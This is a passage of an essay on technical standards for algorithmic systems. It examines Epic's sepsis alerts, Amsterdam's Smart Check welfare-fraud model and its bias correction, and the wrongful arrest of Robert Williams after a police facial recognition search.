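Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that Epic disputed the findings. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the drop from Epic's figures to how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated onset from the moment a clinician intervened. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was correct on its own definition. The sepsis model therefore also had a target problem, and the 2021 result alone cannot show how much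 the change of hospital mattered.

### An alert that followed the doctors

How onset is dated matters because a doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures, a lactate test or antibiotics, and the model calculates its score from a patient record that includes those orders. A score that rises after the orders may look like a good prediction even though the doctor already suspected sepsis.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. The AUC was 0.87 when they included every score up to discharge. It fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47 when they also excluded scores from after the first sign that clinicians were acting. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had acted before the patient met the criteria.

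All three numbers are correct measurements of the same model. A standard that required developers to report an AUC, without specifying which predictions to include, would have let a developer publish 0.87 for an alert that gave doctors almost no information beyond what they already suspected.

### The second version

Epic released a new model in 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* quotes the company as saying that work began in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study appeared, so the criticism did not prompt the new model. Epic adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis, and hospitals could now train the model on their own patients' records.

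The new version is clearly better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had tuned it to local data. It beat the old version at all four, and its AUC fell only slightly when the study counted only scores from before clinicians acted. Currey and Tarabichi's 2025 study of an emergency department had also found a large improvement in AUC, from 0.77 to 0.90.

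But results still varied widely between the four systems:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert setting that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case within the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases with no usable score before onset | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

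If Michigan had copied Emory's alert setting of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Patient mix explains part of the variation. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a nine-hospital study in which the original model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. Sepsis is harder to pick out in very sick people because they have abnormal readings for many reasons.

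The base rate also affects results separately, as it did with COMPAS. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, yet a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than in Oregon. Among the patients scored, sepsis occurred in 1.8% of visits at MetroHealth and 6.4% in Oregon. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon, and the alert had still distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it equally well, about half of the patients it flagged would have had sepsis instead of a fifth.

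The last row of the table depends on how quickly a hospital can draw and analyse blood, which varies between hospitals. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour of a visit if there is no blood count yet, because those scores are unreliable. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria within that first hour without a blood count, so the model could not give a usable warning for them.

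Even within one health system, the model's performance depends on where the patient is and how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version at Mass General Brigham, recording its scores without showing them to staff. For predictions of sepsis within eight hours, the AUC was 0.90 in emergency departments and 0.76 in intensive care. Over whole visits, it was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under the definition behind Medicare's quality measure and 0.85 under the one used for national surveillance. The number of patients counted as having sepsis also ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition.

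This time, Dutta and colleagues got a result comparable to the AUC of 0.84 to 0.88 that Epic, the developer, had reported on Sepsis-3. They think local training may explain why.

### When staff have no time for the alert

In April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, the University of Michigan switched off the original model's alerts because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021) considers two explanations. The new patients may have made the model less accurate. Alternatively, the alerts may have been accurate but disruptive because wards lacked the staff to answer them; more than a quarter of hospitalised COVID-19 patients in that first wave needed intensive care or died. Testing the model's accuracy could detect only the first problem.

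Extra capacity to respond to alerts can improve outcomes. RWJBarnabas Health connected another Epic score, which estimates whether a patient is deteriorating, directly to its rapid response teams. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports 18% lower mortality. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) describes the result as an association, so other changes at the hospitals may have contributed. Still, alerting a rapid response team is a different intervention from adding a warning to a busy nurse's screen, whatever the score's AUC.

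There is little evidence that the sepsis model itself saves lives. Dutta and colleagues know of one study suggesting that it might, a before-and-after comparison in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44%. They warn that the hospital identified sepsis from billing codes, and that the odds may have fallen because it started to notice milder cases.

### What kind of standard would have caught these faults?

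Both cases give defenders of technical standards considerable evidence. Researchers found the faults through measurement, and the largest repair, a change to one column of training data, did not require reforming American health care first.

Measurement can even help developers choose the target. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a metric called AEquity and tests it on the care-management data. With 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available, it identified which of three targets would produce the least bias. But a person had to include illness as well as cost among those targets. If a developer had supplied only measures of spending, AEquity could only have identified the least biased of them.

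For the care-management algorithm, a useful standard would require the developer to state what goal the target stands for, name the groups for whom the target and the goal might differ, and compare the scores with at least one direct measure of that goal. The requirement in TS 12791 to consider stand-in labels might not have been enough, because a developer could truthfully have written that cost and illness are highly correlated. Comparing how ill patients in different groups were at the same score would have revealed the disparity, provided that the developer had clinical records as well as insurance claims.

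Someone outside the development team, such as a nurse who knows which insured patients never make it to appointments, should also be able to challenge the choice. This should happen before training, at what NIST calls the pre-design stage, because people may be less willing to question the choice once they have a working model and a reassuring accuracy score.

The sepsis alert needed testing at each hospital, and Mass General Brigham's silent trial is a good model. A standard could require each hospital to use its own patients, count only predictions made before staff act, report how many alerts it takes to find a case, and repeat the test when its patient population changes. Small hospitals would struggle with this. The two smallest in the Mass General Brigham study had a combined 19 to 102 cases in more than five months, depending on the definition of sepsis, so they would need to pool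 their results with similar hospitals.

Setting a pass mark would be harder. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a model might be useful if 60% of its alerts were right. In Dutta and colleagues' study, the new version stayed below 50% at every setting, so a standard with that threshold would have banned it. That seems too strict for a ward where a nurse responds to an alert with a two-minute check, but reasonable for one where every flagged patient gets antibiotics. The hospital has to decide how many false alarms its staff can handle.

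It also has to act on the answer. In August 2025, three years after the better version came out, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original.

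## Amsterdam's welfare model: careful bias correction that did not hold

In 2021 the Dutch government resigned over its treatment of parents who had claimed childcare benefits. A risk model had helped the tax authority decide whom to check, and many parents fell into debt when officials demanded the money back. Amsterdam was by then building its own model to screen welfare applications and wanted to avoid a repeat. The city chose a definition of fairness, found that the model did not meet it, and corrected the model. When the city tried the corrected model on real applicants, bias reappeared in the opposite direction. Amsterdam switched the model off, unlike the hospitals that kept their old sepsis alert.

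### The childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the tax authority scored benefit applications by how likely they were to be incorrect. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), one risk factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

A high score could have serious consequences because the recovery rules were harsh. *The Venice Commission and Transnational Constitutional Advice* (De Visser, 2022) describes thousands of parents whom the authorities wrongly labelled as fraudsters and charged large sums over small paperwork mistakes. Officials' practices made things worse. The Dutch state commission against discrimination and racism reports in *Principes voor profilering* (Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, 2026) that nationality also affected how intensively officials checked parents and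 pursued repayment. Parents had little or no access to their own files.

*Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026), the finance ministry's progress report on compensation, states that 69,577 parents had applied by the end of 2025. The government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000. Press reports of possible overcompensation have since prompted questions in parliament, so the count may not be exact.

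Testing the model could have caught part of this. A reviewer would have seen nationality in the list of inputs and probably found a disparity by comparing selection rates. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later found that the authority had selected parents of non-Dutch origin for checks considerably more often. But no test of the model would have shown what happened to parents after selection. If the developers had only removed nationality, the same rules would have ruined a different mix of families over the same small mistakes.

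Complaints exposed that part of the problem earlier. The Venice Commission (2021), which advises European governments on constitutional law, drew on a 2017 report by the Dutch ombudsman about the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families. The commission found failures in all branches of government, including the courts and parliament. An audit of a risk score would not have covered those failures.

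### What Amsterdam built

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. This may delay payments. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong.

In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the first selection. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias. According to one internal document, the projected savings were €2.4 million a year, and up to 125 residents would be spared debt collection. These figures appear in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the Pulitzer Center's republished story of a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper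 *Trouw*. The city gave the reporters its code and several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' data, so it ran the reporters' tests on that data itself.

The developers chose an "explainable boosting machine", a model whose predictions people can trace back to individual inputs. It used 15 inputs, including assets, previous benefits and the number of addresses on file. The team left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can reveal ethnicity. Applications that scored above 0.56 went forward for investigation.

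The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* identifies two weaknesses in these data. Staff had labelled more than half of the cases "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation. If caseworkers had been quicker to see a problem in a foreign applicant's file, the model could learn the same bias.

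The city planned for people to check the model's output. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public register of government algorithms, one employee would check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another would investigate, and a third would make the final decision. The city also planned to train staff not to trust the model too much.

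### Which wrong flags to equalise

Amsterdam decided to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. If the model wrongly flagged 10 of every 100 Dutch applicants, it should wrongly flag 10 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants too. The city reasoned that unnecessary investigations were the main harm, so groups should bear them equally.

Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the original model:

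| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The last row favours non-Dutch applicants and the other three favour Dutch ones, the kind of conflict that arose over COMPAS. The city's choice was reasonable, but meeting its definition would not have given people with nothing to investigate the same chance of being flagged. In these data, they made up about 40% of non-Dutch applicants and 53% of Dutch applicants. If the model had wrongly flagged exactly 14% of all applicants in each group, it would have met the definition, but a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would have had a 35% chance of being flagged, against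 26% for a Dutch one.

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts checked the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

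The team examined the caseworkers' decisions in the same way, which few organisations do before they replace people with a model. Caseworkers erred in the other direction, as they were more likely to send Dutch nationals and women to an unnecessary investigation.

### How reweighting works

To correct the model, the team used reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts during training. It gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less among applicants with a problem, and did the reverse among applicants without one.

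Suppose the training data cover 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and investigators found problems in 40 of the Western cases and 60 of the non-Western ones. The model's inputs exclude nationality but include whether an applicant has had several addresses, which is true of 20 Western and 80 non-Western applicants. Within each group, people with several addresses are no more likely to have a problem than anyone else.

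The model uses only the combined figures. Of the 100 people with several addresses, 56 had a problem (8 Western and 48 non-Western), compared with 44 of the 100 people with one address. The model therefore treats having several addresses as a warning sign, although the pattern comes entirely from the difference between the two groups. If it flags everyone with several addresses, it wrongly flags 12 of the 100 Western applicants and 32 of the 100 non-Western ones.

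Reweighting removes the difference by making each group count as if half its members had a problem, which is the average for the whole dataset:

| | Cases | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, problem | 40 | 50/40 = 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, no problem | 60 | 50/60 = 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, problem | 60 | 50/60 = 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, no problem | 40 | 50/40 = 1.25 | 50 |

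Among people with several addresses, the cases with a problem now add up to 8 × 1.25 + 48 × 0.83 = 50, and those without one to 12 × 0.83 + 32 × 1.25 = 50. Having several addresses no longer predicts whether a case has a problem, so training no longer leads the model to use it.

The method worked on the data the city already had. The reweighted model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and in internal testing it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that the original model was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and that reweighting widened the gap. The city did not notice this because it had not checked whether applicants had children.

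### The pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model, this time with real consequences. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports, it also increased the number of investigations, but the chance of an investigation finding something barely changed.

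The excess of flags is fairly simple to explain, because a model trained on data in which half the cases have a problem will overestimate the risk when far fewer do. A higher cut-off could have fixed that, and a routine check of the scores against a representative sample of applications should have revealed it. Lighthouse Reports found no such simple explanation for the reversed bias.

Balance achieved in training data can disappear in several ways when a model is used on new cases. The weights apply to a fixed set of past cases and do not constrain how the model treats new ones. Amsterdam's past cases also covered only people whom someone had already chosen to investigate, while the pilot covered everyone who applied. Suppose the reweighted model relies on irregular income, which in the old data led it to wrongly flag 15 of every 100 people in both the Dutch and non-Dutch groups. If the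 new Dutch applicants include more people coming off seasonal work, the same model might wrongly flag 20 of every 100 Dutch applicants but still only 15 of every 100 others.

The measurement of bias may also have been flawed, the same problem that arrest records posed for COMPAS. Staff decide whether a flag was wrong, so if they find fault more readily with foreign applicants' paperwork, more flags on foreign applicants will count as correct and the model will look biased against Dutch applicants.

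Finally, some of the reversal may have been chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men. With a 22% gap, it would have wrongly flagged about 98 of the women. Even if the model treated men and women identically, a gap at least that large in either direction would appear about 15% of the time.

The city's conclusion was less definite than the journalists'. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, reports that the final evaluation found the bias analysis inconclusive. It also reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, which contradicts Lighthouse Reports. The accounts also differ on whether caseworkers assessed the same applications during the pilot. Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed each one in parallel, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced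 the old selection, leaving nothing to compare it with. Lighthouse Reports published its underlying figures, so its account deserves more weight, but the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results when it ran the reporters' tests. The pilot gave good reason to doubt that the correction had held, but it is weaker evidence that the model was worse than caseworkers.

The city could have learned most of this without involving real applicants' benefits. It had tested the original model silently, as Mass General Brigham did with its sepsis alert, but it put the reweighted model straight into a live pilot. A standard could require developers to repeat the silent test on new cases after every correction, because a corrected model is in effect a new model.

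In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not rule out unintended discrimination. The public register entry, last changed in September 2025, still includes the pre-pilot claim that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### Was the purpose wrong?

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, had opposed Smart Check since first hearing about the plan in late 2021. Its objections led the team to remove age and some other inputs. But in March 2022 it advised the city to stop the project, because it considered it disproportionate to process everyone's data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, recalled that "everyone was against it". The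 city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved the project, and the city went ahead.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, also thought the project was beyond repair. He agreed that the city had used every tool advocates of responsible AI recommend, including a bias test and a human rights assessment, but called the result "fundamentally a bad idea". One of his objections was that balance between migrants and other applicants would not guarantee fairness for migrant women, or for migrant women in a particular neighbourhood. Checking all such subgroups is very difficult in practice. Five yes-or-no characteristics divide applicants into 32 groups, so a pilot of 1,600 people would have about 50 in each. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of them, that would be five people per group, too few to compare reliably.

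He objected more broadly that the city was solving the wrong problem. He suggested an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. It could use much the same techniques, but people flagged by mistake would get an unnecessary letter instead of being investigated. Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to address low benefits, burdensome paperwork and its distrust of recipients, which a better selection model would not have changed.

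People who had worked on Smart Check drew a different lesson. Loek Berkers, one of its data scientists, noted that stopping it meant returning to caseworkers, whose selection was biased too. Like the caseworkers, the pilot was biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people should hold a model to a higher standard than the staff it replaces, and pointed out that nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias. The city promised a report on the subject but has postponed it several times. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months to improve the model.

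Groot Wassink required certainty that the model would not discriminate, and the defenders are right that the caseworkers could not have met that standard either. They can also fairly say that the testing worked. The project cost the city roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, and ended before the model came into routine use. In the childcare benefits scandal, the problems were discovered only after families had been harmed.

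Amsterdam had options besides caseworkers and a model. The state commission recommends that the government stop data-driven profiling and check people at random, or check everyone. Random selection would treat groups equally on average but waste far more investigations. If 3% of applicants commit fraud, as the Participation Council's figure suggests, investigating 100 random applicants would uncover about three cases and put 97 other people through the process. Amsterdam's existing investigations found a problem in a little under half of cases, though many were probably errors rather than fraud. Checking everyone can mean more of the intrusion that Smart Check was supposed to reduce. Until 2007, the city visited every applicant at home. Random checks seem reasonable when a check means reading one more document, but much less so when it means a home visit.

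Whether Amsterdam should have built Smart Check therefore depends partly on what happens to the people it flags. Less intrusive investigations might have helped applicants more than any change to the model. The critics objected to Smart Check's purpose, which no bias test could address, so they would have opposed the model even if the pilot had shown it to be perfectly balanced.

### Can a standard require "do not build it" to remain an option?

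Since Smart Check, the Dutch standards body NEN has published NTA 8047, a voluntary agreement on testing profiling algorithms for discrimination. Digital Government's *Technical agreement on testing profiling algorithm now available* (2026) explains that it is meant for systems outside the EU's AI Act, such as rule-based selection. Smart Check, a machine-learning model, would not have been its main target, but the agreement's method is still a useful comparison.

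TNO's *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026), from a Dutch research organisation that helped write the agreement, describes a 65-page document that starts with the algorithm's purpose and context. One of its minimum requirements is to compare each group's share of the people selected with its share of the population. If the two differ significantly, the organisation using the algorithm must justify the difference or revise its approach. The original Smart Check, which flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch ones, would have needed a justification. But defining a purpose is much easier than showing that it is a good one. Amsterdam could have defined Smart Check's purpose in a sentence, and the Participation Council would still have objected.

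Under Dutch equality law, a neutral-looking practice that particularly disadvantages a protected group is lawful only if its aim is legitimate and its means are suitable, proportionate and necessary (Weerts, 2026, *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*). The means are necessary only if there is no less intrusive way to achieve the aim. If clearer forms would prevent the same errors, even an accurate risk model could fail this test. The test applies only when a protected group is disadvantaged, so it would not cover an objection to screening everyone.

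A technical standard could apply this question more widely. It could require an organisation, before development begins, to compare the proposed system with random checks, simpler rules and leaving things as they are, and to record why it rejected each alternative. It could also require the organisation to set conditions for stopping and name someone with the authority to stop. A system would have to be able to meet those conditions, such as performing no more than a stated margin worse than caseworkers. Demanding certainty would amount to deciding not to build the system after the money had been spent. If the people the system would affect advise against it, the standard could require whoever overrules them to publish an answer.

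An auditor could check all of these things, so the requirement would have substance. But an organisation could complete every step and still build something it should not have built. A team that has already hired its data scientists is unlikely to conclude that it should be disbanded. The state commission, citing a 2024 study by the Netherlands Court of Audit, also notes that government bodies assess the risks of their own AI systems and have an incentive to rate those risks as minimal because fewer requirements then apply.

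The decision about purpose therefore belongs with someone outside the project, which in a city means the elected council. A standard cannot give a council that power, but it could require developers to wait for the council's decision before they start. Amsterdam's council members learned of Smart Check in March 2023, shortly before the pilot. They voted on its future on 17 April 2024, five months after the alderman had stopped it.

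## Facial recognition in policing: accurate tests and wrongful arrests

Amsterdam could not measure bias reliably because its own staff decided whether a flag had been wrong. Facial recognition is easier to test because a tester who knows whether two photographs show the same person can count the errors. NIST has published such counts for more than two decades, and the best algorithms now make very few errors under good conditions. American police have still arrested innocent people because of false matches.

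### What NIST measures

Facial recognition software turns each photograph into a template, a mathematical description of the face, and calculates a similarity score for two templates. A score at or above a threshold counts as a match. According to slides by NIST's Patrick Grother, the system's owner sets this threshold as a matter of policy.

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that the software wrongly counts as matches. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two photographs of the same person that it fails to match. Raising the threshold, the similarity score required for a match, lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate.

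A phone that checks its owner's face does a one-to-one comparison. Police usually run a one-to-many search, which compares an unknown face (the probe image) with every photograph in a database (the gallery). NIST tests algorithms that vendors submit for both tasks in its ongoing Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE).

Facial recognition has improved rapidly. In one of Grother's examples, two algorithms from 2014 failed to match photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, while two from 2024 and 2025 matched them strongly. *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (2023) cites accuracy of up to 99.99% on a database of 12 million mugshots under ideal conditions. King, a biometrics researcher, wrote the report for the lawyers of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested.

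### Why a search can produce ten false matches

Suppose an algorithm has a false match rate of one in a million, and police search a gallery of ten million photographs. The expected number of false matches is:

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10

The search would return about ten false matches, plus a correct one if the suspect is in the gallery and the software finds him. A threshold strict enough for a false match rate of one in 100 million would cut the expected number of false matches to 0.1 per search, but the software would miss more of the people police are looking for. This calculation treats a search as ten million separate comparisons. Some one-to-many algorithms work differently, so NIST's *FRTE Demographics* advises testing them separately.

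Police can also run a search without an effective threshold. Michigan State Police staff testified that each algorithm returned either 243 candidates or none. At least 242 of the 243 candidates on such a list are wrong, assuming each is a different person. If the suspect is not in the gallery, all of them are wrong, but the list still ranks one of them first.

A search without a strict threshold can return the real thief even if a blurred picture makes him rank fortieth. But the method relies on people to reject almost everyone the software suggests. James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, estimated that the technology, used by itself, would misidentify someone 96% of the time.

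### The gaps in 2019 and now

In 2019 NIST reported that most of the algorithms it tested performed differently across demographic groups. The gaps were much larger for false positives than for false negatives. False positive rates often varied by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. They were highest for West African, East African and East Asian people and lowest for Eastern Europeans. The most accurate algorithms made far fewer errors, so NIST expected their gaps to be smaller.

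The industry replied that a large ratio can come from small error rates. *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, from the Security Industry Association, cites one algorithm with false match rates of 0.1% for Black women and 0.025% for Black men, which are 10 and 2.5 times the 0.01% rate for white men. An error rate of 0.1% may be tolerable when one person unlocks one phone. But searching for a Black woman's face among a million photographs of other Black women would produce about 1,000 false matches, compared with 100 for a white man's face among a million photographs of other white men.

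The two kinds of error also have different remedies. Better photography helps prevent false non-matches, which can be caused by bad lighting on dark skin or a camera at the wrong height. False matches happen even with excellent photographs, and one possible cause is that the developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from a group.

The demographic gaps persisted in the September 2026 results, according to *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026). A month earlier, *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reported that the leading algorithms' results on the older benchmarks were converging and that competition was moving to demographic performance and difficult images.

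How far the gaps between groups have narrowed since 2019 depends on the algorithm and the measure. If false matches fell from 100 to 10 per million in one group and from 10 to 1 per million in another, the difference would shrink from 90 to 9 per million, but the first group would still face ten times the risk of a false match.

### How a summary hides a badly served group

Buyers want one number for fairness, and each obvious choice can mislead them. Consider two invented algorithms tested on ten groups of equal size.

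| | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| False matches per million comparisons | 2 in nine groups, 32 in the other | 5 in eight groups, 0.5 and 9.5 in the others |
| Average | 5 | 5 |
| Worst group divided by best | 16 | 19 |
| Worst group divided by average | 6.4 | 1.9 |

A and B have the same average. The worst-to-best ratio makes A look slightly fairer, although A's worst-served group gets more than three times as many false matches as B's. The ratio is also unstable. The rate for B's best-served group, half a false match per million, might come from a single false match in two million comparisons. A second false match would halve B's ratio to 9.5, even if the algorithm had not changed.

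NIST publishes several measures side by side, including the error rate of the worst-served group, which makes its table much more useful than a single score. But a buyer can still misread it. For example, the table's ratio between East Africa and Eastern Europe is the geometric mean of the ratios for ten combinations of age and sex (the tenth root of their product). If nine of those ratios were 1 and the tenth, for women over 65, were 100, the combined ratio would be only 1.6. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) describes research by the testing company Fime and academic partners, which likewise found that no single metric can reliably assess demographic bias.

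The international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10, published in October 2024, sets requirements for estimating and reporting how a biometric system's performance varies between demographic groups (ISO, 2024). Performance includes failures to capture or enrol a face, shifts in scores, recognition errors and processing time. The published scope also covers how to define groups, report statistical uncertainty and set operational thresholds. Testers need to know the population's demographics but not the details of the algorithm.

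The scope describes a measurement standard and mentions no maximum gap between groups that a system must stay within to pass. It also covers systems in operational use, which matters because police images can be much worse than those in a laboratory test.

### From a blurred image to an arrest

On 2 October 2018, a man stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The security camera filmed him at an angle and in poor light, and he was wearing a baseball cap. In March 2019, Detroit police sent three stills to the Michigan State Police, where an analyst compared one of them with about 49 million images, including driving licence photographs and mugshots.

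King estimates that the thief's face measured about 43 by 44 pixels, with 17 to 20 pixels between the eyes. In the datasets of a 2019 NIST evaluation, the average distance between the eyes ranged from 38 pixels for webcam pictures to 113 for mugshots. King knew of no large-scale evaluation on faces that small.

The results should have raised doubts. One algorithm listed Robert Williams ninth, matching the photograph from an expired driving licence. His newer licence photograph was in the same database but did not appear in the results. The second algorithm did not list him at all, and a separate FBI system returned nobody. The analyst chose Williams from 486 candidate images, but recorded the quality of the probe image as "poor". On the comparison form, eight of the 13 facial features were marked as obstructed or poorly visible. A supervisor, who received only the two photographs, approved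 the choice in four minutes.

The report sent to Detroit carried a warning in capital letters that it was not a positive identification and did not give probable cause, the legal basis for an arrest. The detective then put Williams's current licence photograph in a six-photo line-up.

According to the *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed on Williams's behalf, a sales assistant had spoken face to face with the thief for about 25 seconds, but the shop did not want to force its employees to appear in court. Police showed the line-up to a security contractor who had only watched the video and already knew that facial recognition had produced a match. She picked Williams with a still from the video in front of her and the detective standing nearby.

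Her choice of Williams from the six photographs added almost no evidence. The software had suggested him because he resembled the man in the picture, and she compared him with the same picture. Even a real eyewitness might have picked him, because a search of 49 million images is likely to find a lookalike, and nobody had chosen the other five photographs that way. In a brief for a later Detroit case, ACLU (2024) calls an identification based solely on a search result "inherently suggestive".

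According to the complaint, the detective never checked where Williams had been during the theft. He had been driving home from work, outside Detroit. The detective also suspected the thief of stealing from other shops, but a number plate linked to those thefts had no connection to Williams. The warrant request said that facial recognition had produced "a hit", but omitted that the contractor was not an eyewitness. On 9 January 2020, police arrested Williams outside his home in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours.

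The complaint and King's report present Williams's side, and Detroit later settled without admitting liability. But Craig himself called the detective's work "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work".

### How much a technical standard could have done

A good technical standard could have stopped this search before it produced a name. King recommends a quality check that rejects images based on objective measures such as resolution and brightness, and says commercial systems usually include one. Vendors had told him some algorithms could reliably process faces with 35 pixels between the eyes if everything else was nearly ideal. This image had about half that many. A minimum similarity score might also have excluded Williams, though King did not have his score and only suspected it was low.

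Better tests would also have helped. NIST's 2019 demographic study used no surveillance images, and NIST told system owners to measure accuracy on their own operational images. ISO/IEC 19795-10 gives police forces a method for checking for differences between demographic groups in these tests.

Public testing also deserves some credit for the improvement in the algorithms, though King attributes the gains mainly to deep neural networks. A public ranking lets buyers compare products without relying on advertising, and gives vendors a reason to fix weaknesses that competitors can see. It also lets unknown companies prove themselves. *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality* (Singal, 2026) reports that a little-known American developer, TrueSight Laboratories, rose rapidly up the one-to-many rankings. NIST has since required new participants to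 reach a minimum one-to-one accuracy before entering the one-to-many test (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*), but vendors do not have to meet that threshold to sell to the police.

Even if Michigan had used the best algorithm in the world, a search set to return a full list of candidates would still have returned innocent people if the thief had no photograph in the database. Those people might have looked more like him than the ones a weaker algorithm would return. In King's words, "the automatic face recognition did what it was configured to do". NIST's tests also do not cover whether a detective looks for an alibi, or whom he invites to a line-up.

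The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights (2024) found that standards for using facial recognition were missing at every stage, from developers to government training and oversight. It also noted that many researchers and civil rights advocates think standards will not be enough unless the government actively ensures responsible use. The Williams case supports both points, because standards for image quality and line-ups were missing and the police ignored a clear written warning they already had.

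### What Detroit changed

In June 2024, Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000, as White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reported, and to change its procedures. The new rules appear in U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024), and they address most of the failures in the case:

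- Police may use facial recognition only for serious violent crimes and first-degree home invasion, so a theft like the one at Shinola would not qualify.
- An examiner must reject an unsuitable image. A second examiner and a supervisor must approve any lead.
- The lead or vetting report must state how many other photographs of the person were in the database and when each was taken. In Williams's case, this would have drawn attention to the missing match with his newer licence.
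- Before a photo line-up, a supervisor must confirm that independent, reliable evidence points to the suspect. The witness must have seen the offender in person.
- An officer who does not know which person is the suspect must show the photographs one at a time, and nobody may tell the witness about the facial recognition search.
- Police may not arrest someone, or ask for a warrant, on a facial recognition lead and a line-up alone.

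The department also agreed to audit arrests and warrants that followed facial recognition leads between February 2017 and August 2023, and to notify prosecutors of any that lacked independent evidence.

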